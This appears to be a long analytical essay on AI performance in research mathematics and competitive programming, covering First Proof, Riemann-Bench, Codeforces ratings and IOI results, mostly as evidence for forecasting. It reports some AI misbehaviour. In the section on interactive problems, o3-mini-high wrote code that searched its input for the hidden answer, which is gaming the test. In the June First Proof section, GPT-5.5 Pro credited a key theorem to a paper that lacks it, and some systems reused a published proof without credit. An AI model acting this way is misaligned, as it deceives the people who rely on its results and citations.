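Contestants know that every contest problem has a short solution using school mathematics, so it makes sense for them to keep trying after an hour without progress. A mathematician working on an open problem has no such assurance. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that known methods can prove a statement, and an 80% chance that she would find the proof within a month if they can. After a month without success, the chance that known methods are enough has fallen to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or about 17%. She has to decide whether to carry on, look for a counterexample or work on something else.

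Unlike a contest, research has no syllabus or time limit. *Riemann-Bench* (Garre, Knutsen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the IMO draws its problems from algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory and leaves out calculus. A researcher may need a result from a distant field without knowing it exists, and can return to a problem over several years as she learns new methods.

Researchers also choose their own questions. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) write in *First Proof* that most of the important parts of modern research involve working out what the question is and developing a framework in which to answer it. Their example is the Poincaré conjecture, a statement about three-dimensional spaces. Grigori Perelman proved it only after William Thurston had developed a new way of thinking about geometric objects and Richard Hamilton had found a way to describe how they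 change.

As in a contest, the organisers of First Proof state each problem precisely and already have a short solution. But some of the problems ask whether a statement is true, so a system can spend all its effort trying to prove the wrong answer.

### February: ten problems and no official marking

The organisers took the first ten problems from their own unpublished work. Most were lemmas, intermediate results used to prove a larger theorem, and each had a proof of about five pages or less. Many would not have been important enough to publish alone. The organisers first tested models from Google and OpenAI on about 20 candidate problems, and dropped any for which a model found an existing answer they had not known about. The best public models proved two of the final ten, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*.

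The organisers published the problems on 5 February 2026 and kept their own proofs encrypted until 13 February. Anyone could take part, and nobody checked how much people had helped the models. Amateurs and mathematicians who built networks of public models solved only one more problem than the models had solved alone. Google DeepMind and OpenAI did much better with internal systems.

Google's system, Aletheia, solved six of the ten First Proof problems. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, ran two versions of it on every problem and counted the better answer. One version solved four problems and the other solved five. The experts the team consulted disagreed about one of the six solutions, which five of seven accepted and two found too sketchy. Both versions returned no answer on the remaining four problems, so mathematicians didn't have to check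 wrong answers to them.

OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) lists five proofs as probably correct. OpenAI had also counted a sixth, but withdrew it after reading the official commentary. Its staff used a model still in training. They sometimes suggested that it retry a promising strategy, asked it to expand proofs after experts had commented, and for some problems picked the best of a few attempts. Three problems appear on both companies' lists, so the two companies together solved eight.

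OpenAI guessed that a university department working in the right fields could conceivably solve many of the ten February problems in a week. This untested guess is the closest thing to a human baseline for those problems.

### June: independent tests and anonymous referees

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the June round, in which the organisers ran every system themselves. Mathematicians from many fields contributed problems with proofs of at most eight pages. They first tried the problems on several public models for up to 30 minutes, and none of those models solved any of the final ten. Gilbert, in *First Proof, Second Proof*, recalls that the contributors prepared about 20 questions and that the team called a question "broken" if a model solved it or came close. Because of this screening, the scores probably understate the share of short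 research lemmas that AI could prove.

Each system had 24 hours, one attempt at each problem and no human help. The rules allowed only public models, which excluded Aletheia. OpenAI entered GPT-5.5 Pro without a harness. A team from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University entered a harness called ProofCouncil, and a team from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) entered another. Both relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro. Princeton's harness, Momus, used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

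Thirty specialists refereed the 39 answers, with two or three reading each one. The organisers replaced the systems' names with animal names. Referees could call an answer essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. The organisers counted the top two grades as passes. An error was minor if the referee was confident that a mathematician in the field could fix it without anyone checking the correction. A correct and comprehensible proof could not be graded below minor revisions, however poor its writing or citations.

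Seven of the ten problems received a passing answer from at least one system. ProofCouncil gave passing answers to six, GPT-5.5 Pro and the UCLA harness to five each, and Momus, which had technical faults, to one.

Accounts of these scores differ. Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, also gives ProofCouncil six. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* gives ProofCouncil six or seven and GPT-5.5 Pro four or five, because some answers fell close to the border between minor and major revisions. The October announcement by First Proof (2026) implies that ProofCouncil scored seven in June and GPT-5.5 Pro five. ProofCouncil's seventh is probably problem 6, which it left unanswered because of server errors. GPT-5.5 Pro alone solved that problem, so the organisers thought ProofCouncil could plausibly have solved it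 too. By the recorded verdicts, ProofCouncil scored six, and the four systems together scored seven.

### Human effort was a poor guide to what AI could prove

First Proof has no human test-takers, but many of the June contributors recorded how long their own solutions took. The table shows those accounts beside the AI results.

| June problem | Time the contributors reported | Systems that passed |
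|---|---|---|
| 7, combinatorial topology | A few hours | 4 of 4 |
| 1, computability theory | Several days | 3 of 4 |
| 4, metric geometry | Two weeks, at a third of working time | 0 of 4 |
| 5, stochastic equations | Four to five weeks | 1 of 4 |
| 6, lattice theory | Four to five months | 2 of 3 |

GPT-5.5 Pro proved the statement in problem 6 for $11, well ahead of the forecast based on how long people need for a problem, which put three-month projects in 2029. But the comparison overstates what the model did, because it was given the statement to prove. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy spent their three months working on a larger conjecture, and realised only partway through that they could prove a stronger result than they had been aiming for.

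How close a problem is to published work seems to explain the results better than how much human effort it took. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Castelvecchi that the unsolved problems tended to be further from anything in the literature, but were not necessarily harder. Problem 2 is a variant of a question about paper Möbius bands that had been open for almost 50 years. Richard Schwartz, who contributed the problem, had spent about four years solving the original question, and three systems solved the variant by adapting his published proof.

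AI systems sometimes found new arguments. ProofCouncil's answer to problem 5 used a different argument from the contributors' proof and established a stronger intermediate result. All three referees called it essentially flawless. On problem 3, no system found the connection with a known conjecture that was the main idea of the human solution. ProofCouncil's answer to that problem received a passing grade even though it was partial, and it included some cases the referees considered new.

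### October: nine problems out of ten

The October problems had proofs of up to 12 pages. The organisers ran five systems between 2 and 5 October, again for up to 24 hours each, and 30 referees met to mark the anonymous answers. This time a wrong answer could earn a negative score, which gave systems a reason to return nothing when they had no proof. Referees scored correctness from −1 to 1, and an average of 0.5 counted as a solution (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, 2026). The models in the table come from First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026).

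| System | Main models | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, with several others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra without a harness | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege, from Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems, and GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven. ProofCouncil solved three problems that Astra missed, and Astra solved the one that ProofCouncil missed. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 63% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that the harness helped.

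Public models without a harness solved two problems in February, five in June and seven in October, while the limit on the length of the human proof rose from five pages to eight and then twelve. The models are clearly improving, but how fast is uncertain. Five out of ten is compatible with a true success rate from about 24% to 76%, and seven out of ten with one from about 40% to 89%. The rounds also used different problems, screening and marking, so a trend line through the three scores would be a poor basis for a forecast.

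### Cost, missing steps and missing citations

Harnesses cost far more to run than the models inside them. In June GPT-5.5 Pro attempted all ten problems for $117. The UCLA harness cost $4,799, or 41 times as much, and passed on the same number of problems. ProofCouncil cost $3,186, including $951 on problem 4, which it failed to solve. In October GPT-6 Astra cost $36 and ProofCouncil cost $1,888, so the harness's two additional solutions cost about $926 each. That may be cheap compared with weeks of a mathematician's time, but a failed attempt can cost just as much, and someone still has to check it to find out that it failed.

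It can be difficult to tell whether a proof is correct. The June referees repeatedly saw proofs that covered the routine steps in meticulous detail but glossed over the hardest one. On problem 8, GPT-5.5 Pro gave a vague paragraph where the crucial argument should have been. On problem 4, it deduced the answer from a theorem that it attributed to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who contributed the problem. Guth's paper did not contain the theorem, which was essentially the statement the model had to prove.

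Contest graders can deal with such gaps more easily than a mathematician checking a new proof, because they have an official solution and a marking scheme. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, described the difficulty of checking the answers as a main finding of the June round. A forecaster who counts correct proofs but ignores the effort of checking them will therefore overestimate how much work AI saves a mathematician.

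When an AI cites its sources poorly, it is harder to judge what a correct proof shows about its ability. Some of the answers to problem 2 reused Schwartz's terminology and the labels in his argument without crediting him. Adapting a published proof is real mathematical work, but a reader who did not know the earlier paper would have credited the AI with inventing the method. By October the citations had improved, though referees judged them adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers and seven of ProofCouncil's.

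### Kimi K3: full marks and then none

Kimi K3 scored all 42 points on the 2026 IMO problems in Deedy Das's private test. Less than three months later, Humanize, the system built on Kimi K3, took a research test at a total cost of about $2,000, and every answer contained major errors. Of the cases in which a contest score and a research test disagree, this is the sharpest, because both results come from the same model.

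Bad luck probably does not explain the whole gap. GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems and Humanize solved none. If the two systems were equally good, there would be only a 1.6% chance that the same one solved all seven problems on which they differed. But ten problems are too few to show that Humanize's success rate is close to zero, because a system able to solve a quarter of such problems would still solve none of the ten about 6% of the time.

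There is more doubt about the effect of the harness, because First Proof did not test Kimi K3 without one. GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems alone, but MerLean, which used the same model, solved only four, so an unsuitable harness may lower a model's score. Kimi K3 might have solved a problem or two without Humanize. But not all of its failed attempts were near misses, and the referees considered the system generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. That would put it about ten months behind the leading models, whereas Epoch AI had measured a lag of roughly four months for open-weight models on general benchmarks.

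The contest score is also uncertain. Kimi K3 scored 35 points in Cline's test, but no official IMO grader marked either set of answers. An experiment by Jiang and colleagues shows that AI reviewers can be too generous. The AI agents in the researchers' harness reviewed their own results and rejected 3 of 831. A separate AI reviewer then examined 206 of the accepted results and rejected 20.

### Riemann-Bench and the distance between contests and research

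Riemann-Bench is useful here because it tests many models on the same difficult problems. Garre and colleagues at Surge AI collected 25 private problems from professors, graduate students and former IMO medallists with doctorates. The problems came from the contributors' own research and often took them weeks. Two other experts had to solve each problem from scratch before it entered the test. Every problem has a single exact answer, so the test, unlike First Proof, does not require a proof.

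Seven models attempted each problem 100 times, with access to search and programming tools. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6%, and the others scored between 2% and 4%. The same models or close variants had nearly perfect scores on the AIME and gold-level scores on the IMO.

A model could average about 6% by solving every problem in 6 of 100 runs, or by always solving one or two of the 25 problems and never solving the rest. More attempts would help only in the first case. If a model solves a problem in *c* of *n* runs, the estimated chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. A model that solves every problem in 6 of 100 runs would have a 48% chance of solving any given problem within ten attempts.

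Garre and colleagues concluded that research-level mathematics remained substantially beyond the models of the time. Within months this was out of date, at least for their own test, *Riemann-bench*. GPT-5.6 Sol led Surge AI's leaderboard for the test in October 2026 with 74.4%, and by late November Gemini 4 Neon was first with 84%, according to *DAYJOB*, where Surge AI lists scores on all its tests.

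The rise from 6% to 84% exaggerates the progress, because the scores of older models rose too. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 6% in the original paper to 33.6% in October, and GPT-5.2 from 2% to 37.6%. Surge AI may have given the models more test-time compute, or changed the problems or the marking. Comparing models within the October leaderboard avoids this problem. There, GPT-5.6 Sol's odds of a correct answer are nearly five times those of GPT-5.2, still a large improvement for models released in the same twelve months.

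The October leaderboard also includes four models that Cline had tested on the 2026 IMO.

| Model | IMO 2026, Cline's test | Riemann-Bench, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42 | 74.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 41 | 60.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 35 | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30 | 10.4% |

The models rank in the same order on both tests. Kimi K3 got the same score as GPT-5.2 on Riemann-Bench, which fits the First Proof referees' view that Kimi K3 was closer to the models of late 2025 than to the leaders. Cline's IMO scores therefore correctly indicated that Kimi K3 was behind the leaders, while Das's test hid the difference because all four of its models got the maximum score. Four models are too few to establish a rule, but the case suggests that a contest can rank models usefully until they reach its maximum score. Such a ranking doesn't show how large the differences will be on harder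 problems.

### Problems that nobody had solved

Every problem in First Proof and Riemann-Bench has a known solution, so neither test shows whether AI can settle a question that mathematicians have failed to answer. By the summer of 2026, other evidence suggested that it could. Castelvecchi reports that an OpenAI chatbot solved an 80-year-old problem of Erdős's in May. Epoch AI, in *About FrontierMath* (2026), credits AI with a significant autonomous contribution to the unit distance problem, which is to find how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart.

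OpenAI then announced that Astra, which it had not yet released, had solved ten major open problems. Willison discussed the results on 1 August. A list of successes does not give a success rate. Ten solutions would suggest that Astra could solve most open problems of that kind if it had attempted twelve, but very few if it had attempted a thousand.

The date of a solution may also be weak evidence of when models became able to find it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* notes that OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable later proved one of the ten results, the existence of nonsofic groups, through their ordinary chat interfaces. Models may therefore have been able to solve at least some of the problems before Astra, if somebody had asked them to. A lag that forecasters calculate from announcement dates can thus be too long.

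FrontierMath Erdős gives a success rate over every problem tried, and GPT-6 Astra's 3% is about two problems out of 68. But the set contains only significant problems that were still open in August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), and AI systems had already solved a number of Erdős problems by then. Leaving those out lowers the rate, which is the opposite of the bias from announcing only successes. To avoid both biases, *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) draws conjectures at random from recent preprints.

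### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It states that the zeros of a particular function all lie on one line, apart from an easily described set. The position of those zeros determines how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from a simple estimate.

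The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, as their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Michael Rubinstein (2026) also confirmed it, along with a 76,000-line version and a proof of the generalised hypothesis for a wider family of functions. A Lean proof avoids the main weakness the First Proof referees found, because the computer checks the hardest step as strictly as the easiest.

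Alpöge guided the approach for part of the work, but Mowshowitz, in his account of the proof, quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Mathematicians had tried for 167 years without success, so Claude's contribution was probably decisive. But the result doesn't show that Claude could have found the approach alone. It is strong evidence that a mathematician and an AI together can solve problems that mathematicians couldn't, and weaker evidence about when AI will match mathematicians on its own.

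### How long research took to follow the gold medal

The table dates the main results from the first gold-level IMO scores in July 2025.

| Date | Result | Months after IMO gold |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Internal systems at Google and OpenAI solve six and five First Proof problems | 7 |
| May 2026 | An OpenAI chatbot solves an 80-year-old Erdős problem | 10 |
| June 2026 | ProofCouncil, using public models, solves six First Proof problems | 11 |
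| August 2026 | OpenAI announces Astra's solutions to ten open problems | 13 |
| October 2026 | ProofCouncil solves nine First Proof problems | 15 |
| November 2026 | Alpöge and Claude prove the Riemann hypothesis | 16 |

These dates add to the evidence that the 2023 survey's gap of twelve years or more was far too long, although many First Proof problems do not meet the survey's standard of a publishable theorem.

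The lag may also explain Kimi K3's failure. OpenAI needed about seven months to go from a gold-level IMO score to solving five of the easier February problems, while Kimi K3 had less than three months between its IMO test and the October round. If Moonshot AI's models took as long as OpenAI's, they would begin to solve First Proof problems in the first half of 2027. The next round, in January 2027, will provide an early check because it will test open-weight systems separately. However, one laboratory's lag is weak evidence for another's, especially if the second has less computing power or has trained its models more narrowly for contests.

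### Proving statements and posing questions

In all these cases, the AI system had a statement to prove or a question to answer. First Proof does not test whether AI can choose a worthwhile question, find the right definition or build a theory that other mathematicians will use. Its organisers consider that work at least as important as proving.

Problem 9 in the June round came closest to testing it. The contributors asked for a combinatorial interpretation of certain numbers, meaning a family of objects that those numbers count. Many interpretations can be correct, and mathematicians prefer ones that explain why the numbers arise. Three systems found correct interpretations, all different from the contributors' and from one another. The referees liked ProofCouncil's best and thought it simpler than the human one, but more contrived and less natural.

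Better proving could plausibly lead to better questions, because a system that can quickly test a thousand conjectures will learn which are true. But truth is only part of what makes a conjecture valuable. A computer can check a proof in Lean and reward a model for it, but it has no comparable way to recognise a definition that will reorganise a field. Daniel Litt makes a related point in an essay that Scientific American describes. He imagines a library of every possible proof and argues that mathematicians would get to work there at once, because their job is to understand mathematics.

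In June 2026, the First Proof organisers wrote that they had no concrete proposal for an experiment to measure whether AI can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions. Forecasters therefore have several calibration points for when AI will be able to prove statements that mathematicians give it, but none for when it will be able to pose good questions itself.

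## Codeforces ratings and the programming olympiads

Programming contests avoid the marking problem that the First Proof referees faced. A computer runs each submitted program on hidden tests and accepts it only if it gives the right output within the time and memory limits. AI systems went from just below the median contestant on Codeforces in early 2022 to outscoring every student at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) in August 2026. But most of the best-known ratings and medal scores belong to systems that made many attempts at each problem, and Nvidia built the 2026 system specifically for contests.

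### How a rating works

On the scale that Codeforces uses for both contestants and problems, a contestant with rating *r* solves a problem of difficulty *d* with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*d* − *r*)/400)).

A contestant has even odds of solving a problem that matches their rating, and each 400 points of difference changes the odds by a factor of ten. A contestant rated 1600 therefore has a 9% chance (1 in 11) of solving a problem rated 2000 and a 91% chance of solving one rated 1200. Ratings thus work like log-odds, so if a model's ratings follow a straight line, its log-odds of solving any particular problem do too.

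*LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) estimates a model's rating from its accepted and rejected answers. For any possible rating, the formula gives the probability of each accepted answer, *P*, and of each rejected one, 1 − *P*. The estimate is the rating that makes all the results together most probable, given a mild starting assumption that stops a few lucky answers from producing an extreme figure.

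Without that starting assumption, the best estimate is the rating at which the expected number of solved problems equals the actual number. If a model attempts four problems, rated 1200, 1600, 2000 and 2400, and solves the two easiest, the estimate is 1800, because at that rating its chances of solving them are 97%, 76%, 24% and 3%, which add up to two. If it had also solved the third problem, the estimate would be about 2215. A single answer changes the estimate by more than 400 points in this example, so a reliable rating needs many problems.

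On a fixed set of problems, this method also ignores which ones the model solved. A model that failed the two easiest problems and solved the two hardest would get 1800 too. Few people would produce such results, but models can have unexpected strengths and weaknesses.

Quan and colleagues calculated o1-mini's rating of 1578 differently, by placing the model in the final ranking of a real contest and finding the rating at which its expected rank matched its actual one. A contest rank depends partly on speed, so the evaluator has to decide how quickly the model answered. Zheng and colleagues estimate that assuming instant answers adds 200 to 300 points. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reduces this advantage by giving the model the median score of the people who solved the same problem after the same number of failed attempts. Two published ratings can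 therefore differ by hundreds of points for reasons unrelated to ability.

### Who the percentile refers to

The same performance by DeepMind's AlphaCode ranked very differently depending on the comparison group. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) reports that an average of 54.3% of entrants did better than the system in ten contests from December 2021, which put it slightly below the median. But its estimated rating of 1238 put it in the top 28% of users who had entered a contest in the previous six months. The entrants in a given contest are probably stronger, on average, than everyone who has competed recently.

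The percentile for a given rating can also change. OpenAI later put its o1-preview model, rated 1258, at the 62nd percentile, ten percentile points below AlphaCode, even though its rating was 20 points higher.

Neither Codeforces users nor olympiad contestants are representative of professional programmers. The AlphaCode paper calls recent Codeforces users "a small and selected subset of all programmers". Many professionals never enter contests, and many contestants are still students. A professional who has not practised contest problems might lose to a model on Codeforces and still be far better at maintaining a company's software. Studies of working programmers are therefore more direct evidence of how models compare with experts.

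### From AlphaCode to o3

AlphaCode made up for weak individual answers by generating up to a million programs per problem. It discarded the more than 99% that failed the examples in the problem statement, grouped the rest by how they behaved on new inputs, and submitted one from each of the largest groups, up to ten in total.

The gains from this method were slowing. On a set of validation problems, increasing the number of programs from a thousand to a million raised the share solved from 21.0% to 34.2%, or about 4.4 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, solving 60% would have taken nearly a million times as many programs. As with model size on the MATH test, the trend suggested that much higher scores would need a new method.

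OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward models for reasoning at length before they answered. GPT-4o, a general model from May 2024 without this training, had a Codeforces rating of 808, at the 11th percentile. In September 2024, o1 reached 1673, at the 89th percentile. In December, OpenAI announced o3, which it rated at 2724, high enough for the top 200 active contestants. By the rating formula, GPT-4o had a 0.1% chance of solving a problem rated 2000, and o3 had a 98% chance.

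The o3 rating is for a system that used a lot of test-time compute. It generated 1,162 programs for each problem, and a learned scoring function chose up to ten to submit. On one problem rated 2600, only six of the 1,162 programs were correct, but o3 solved it on its second submission. The rating formula assumes that success becomes less likely as problem ratings rise, but about 2% of the programs were correct on one problem rated 2100, compared with 59% on another rated 2900.

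### What straight-line forecasts would have predicted

In February 2022, AlphaCode's rating was the only one, so a forecaster had no trend to extend. From 2024 onwards, the table shows what a straight line through two earlier ratings would have predicted for the date of the next model.

| Date of forecast | Line through | Next model | Predicted rating | Reported rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | AlphaCode and GPT-4o | o1, September 2024 | 744 | 1673 |
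| September 2024 | AlphaCode and o1 | o3, December 2024 | 1715 | 2724 |
| September 2024 | GPT-4o and o1 | o3, December 2024 | 2322 | 2724 |
| December 2024 | o1 and o3 | o4-mini, April 2025 | 4125 | 2719 |

The line from AlphaCode's rating to GPT-4o's slopes downwards because AlphaCode was a specialised system that generated huge numbers of programs, while GPT-4o was a general model that did not. Anyone extending that line would have forecast that AI would get worse at programming.

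In September 2024 the choice of starting point mattered even more. The line from AlphaCode to o1 rises by 14 points a month and would have reached o3's rating in December 2030. The line from GPT-4o to o1 rises by 216 points a month and would have reached it in February 2025. A forecaster had good reason to prefer the steeper line because OpenAI had tested GPT-4o and o1 on the same contests, but that line rested on two results four months apart.

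Three months later the same approach overestimated the rating instead. The predicted rating of 4125 would have meant a 97% chance of solving even a problem rated 3500, the highest difficulty in OpenAI's test. The comparison is somewhat unfair because o4-mini was a smaller model than o3, but a forecaster who had just seen the rating rise by a thousand points in three months would still have needed to give a very wide range.

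### What the medallists found

By the spring of 2025, some reports claimed that models outperformed elite contestants. Zheng and colleagues, a team that included medallists from international programming contests, tested this in June. They collected 584 problems from Codeforces, the IOI and university contests, and did so as the contests took place, to limit contamination. Each model had one attempt at a problem and could not run code or search the web.

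The best model, o4-mini-high, solved 83.1% of the easy problems, rated up to 2000, and 53.5% of the medium ones, rated up to 3000. None of the 20 models solved any of the hard problems, rated above 3000. o4-mini-high's overall rating was 2116, about 600 points below the rating OpenAI had reported for o4-mini.

A person rated 2116 would probably also have scored zero on the hard problems, since the rating formula gives such a contestant at most a 0.6% chance of solving a problem rated above 3000. The result also did not cover systems allowed more attempts. In OpenAI's tests, published four months earlier, o3 had solved three of 22 problems rated above 3000. It generated 1,162 programs per problem and could run code.

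The medallists' analysis of the failures is more useful for forecasting. They compared 125 rejected programs from o3-mini with 125 from people with similar ratings. The model made 34 more errors in the algorithm's logic but 25 fewer in turning an algorithm into code. Its programs also failed the examples given in the problem in 45 more cases, and it could have caught these failures if it had been able to run its code.

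Models did best on problems that called for standard techniques, even if the code was long, and worst on problems where the program was short but depended on a key observation. On interactive problems, where a program has to send the judge a series of queries, o4-mini-high's rating fell to about 1500. For one of these problems, o3-mini-high wrote a program that searched its input for the hidden answer and would print it if it was there.

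A model and a person with the same rating can therefore have quite different abilities. The difference might favour the model in professional programming, much of which needs careful implementation more than original algorithms. But a professional also has to notice when the obvious approach is wrong, and the medallists found the models weaker at this.

General systems became able to solve the hard problems, as o3's results already suggested, but later scores on the same benchmark are harder to interpret. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) measured 83.8% on LiveCodeBench Pro for the general model GLM-5.2 with one attempt per problem, but they did not give a separate score for the hard problems.

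Codeforces may also have changed in response to AI. Zheng and colleagues found that o4-mini-high's rating fell from above 2300 to around 1900 on newer contests. They suggest that organisers may have begun choosing problems that are difficult for models, to discourage cheating. If so, models could improve while their ratings stay flat or fall.

### How repeated attempts earn a medal

Repeated attempts are especially valuable at the IOI. Each problem is worth 100 points, divided among subtasks that allow simpler or slower solutions. A contestant may submit up to 50 programs for a problem and keeps the best result on each subtask, even if those results come from different programs.

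For example, if a problem has four subtasks worth 25 points each, and every program a model writes has an independent 10% chance of passing each one, the first submission earns 10 points on average and almost never earns full marks. After 50 submissions, the chance of having passed any given subtask is 1 − 0.9^50, or 99.5%, so the average score is above 99. In practice, extra submissions help less, because a model often repeats the same wrong idea.

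By 2025, models that rarely solved a problem on the first try had already reached medal scores with the best of several answers. *Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025), from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, tests models on 235 problems from past IOIs and university world finals. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned full marks on 5.4% of the IOI problems on its first try. Counting the best of five answers to each problem, it scored 292 points on the 2021 IOI, three above the silver threshold. Partial credit explains some of that difference, and the model may have seen the problems before, since they had been public for years.

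The table shows how much the number of submissions affects results in a single contest. OpenAI built o1-ioi for the 2024 IOI, and Ficek and colleagues at Nvidia trained Nano-CC and Ultra-CC for programming contests.

| System and contest | With fewer submissions | With more submissions | Gold threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi, IOI 2024 | 213 (50 per problem) | 362 (10,000 per problem) | about 360 |
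| Nano-CC, IOI 2025 | 291 (1 per problem) | 468 (50 per problem) | 438.3 |
| Ultra-CC, IOI 2025 | 304 (1 per problem) | 502 (50 per problem) | 438.3 |

In 2024 o1-ioi could write programs good enough for gold, but it could not reliably identify them. Its method for choosing which 50 programs to submit for each problem scored 213 points, compared with 156 for choosing at random. When OpenAI submitted 10,000 programs for each problem, the score passed the gold threshold because the judge's scoring identified the best ones. Neither contestants nor programmers whose mistakes reach customers can have thousands of attempts scored this way.

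Without the extra submissions, even a much newer model scored below the average student on two of three IOI problems. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (Alarifi and Alam, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 on one problem each from the IOIs of 2022, 2024 and 2025. The model attempted each problem 81 times, at medium reasoning effort and with one submission per run. It averaged 67 points on the 2022 problem, but only 31 and 25 on the later two, where the average student scored about 37. The comparison was unfair to the model, because the students had up to 50 submissions and saw their results after each one.

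### The 2025 contests

Repeated attempts help a system less at the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC). At the 2025 World Finals, teams of three university students shared one computer for five hours and attempted 12 problems. A program earned credit only if it passed every hidden test. The contest ranked teams by the number of problems solved, used time penalties to break ties, and awarded gold to the top four.

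OpenAI and Google both reported gold-medal performance at the 2025 finals, and smaller systems later did the same on the published problems. Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a model that solved 10 of the 12, which would have placed it fourth. Two of its solutions took more than 100 submissions each. Each failed submission before a correct one adds a 20-minute penalty, so a human team with the same record would have received more than 33 hours of penalties on each of those two problems. But penalties only break ties, so the team could still have won a medal.

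The same model passed the 2025 IOI gold threshold by one point, scoring 439.28, when it could generate up to 2,000 programs per subtask. With a limit of 5,000, it scored 507.66. A forecaster who recorded only "gold" would treat the two results as equal, although the first would have been silver with two fewer points.

Gold-medal scores by AI systems had become common by early 2026, and companies could reach them with open models as well as secret ones. Nobody had yet reported an AI score above the best student's.

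### Nvidia's system at the 2026 IOI

The 2026 IOI took place in Tashkent in August. People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026) reports that nearly 400 students from more than 90 countries and regions took part, and that Xu Qiwen of China won with 498.27 points. The gold threshold was 361.12 out of 600, and Nvidia's system scored 535.4.

The system was not an official entrant, and the IOI did not supervise the run. Nvidia ran it during the contest, with the same two five-hour sessions as the students, no internet access and at most 50 submissions per problem. The problems were not yet public, so it is very unlikely that the system had trained on them. But Nvidia used up to 760 of its advanced GB300 chips, and Ficek and colleagues say that the system and the students did not have equal resources.

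Ultra-CC was trained from Nemotron-3-Ultra, a general model with 550 billion parameters, of which it uses 55 billion at a time. Its developers collected 22,000 problems from two decades of contests and from programming websites, and added tests to each so that a computer could mark any solution. A second model then wrote out its reasoning and solutions, and they trained Ultra-CC to imitate them. For the IOI, they chose GLM-5.2 as the second model because it scored higher than the alternative and wrote shorter answers.

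With one submission per problem on the 2025 IOI problems, the student model, Ultra-CC, earned 59.4% of the points, while its teacher, GLM-5.2, earned 66.0%. Nvidia then compressed Ultra-CC to run 3.7 times faster so that it could produce many more answers, although this lowered its score to 52.8%.

Its test-time method, GenCorrect, worked in five rounds:

1. The model generated up to 200 programs for each problem, and the harness discarded those that did not compile.
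2. The harness chose ten programs that differed as much as possible from one another and submitted them.
3. The judge returned a score for each subtask.
4. The model received the best scores so far and three earlier programs as references, and tried to improve on them in the next round.

In the last round, the model generated 1,000 programs for each problem instead of 200. It also wrote test inputs and a marking script, which the harness used to choose the final ten programs. Over the whole contest, the system could produce 10,800 programs. If these were as long as Ultra-CC's answers in earlier tests, they would total about 900 million tokens.

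An earlier version of Ultra-CC relied on the judge's feedback to reach gold on the 2025 problems. Its average score rose from 343.9 points after the first round to 502.0 after the fifth, passing the gold threshold only after three rounds. The additional rounds helped much less on the ICPC problems, where the average number solved rose from 9.0 to 9.6. Ficek and colleagues attribute this to the ICPC judge, which reports only whether a program passed.

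Nvidia's lead over the students was clear, but another run might not have repeated it. After the contest, the team ran the standard version of GenCorrect five more times on the 2026 problems. The scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8 and averaged 521.7, so at least one run would have finished below Xu.

### What a specialist's win implies

The 2026 result is strong evidence that AI can beat the best students at precisely stated programming problems when a judge scores its attempts. Some professional tasks have the same form. For example, an engineer who wants a program to run faster can measure every version automatically and keep the best. The result is much weaker evidence that AI can decide what a customer needs or change a large program without breaking it, because nobody can score 50 drafts of that work within minutes.

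For a forecaster interested in professional programming, the main question is how likely the win would have been if AI were still far from expert level. Nvidia needed contest problems with automatic marking, a good teacher model and a lot of computing power, and it could have had all of these either way. If she thinks the win had an 80% chance if AI will match professional programmers within five years, and a 60% chance if it won't, the likelihood ratio is 1.33. This raises a prior belief of 20% to only 25%.

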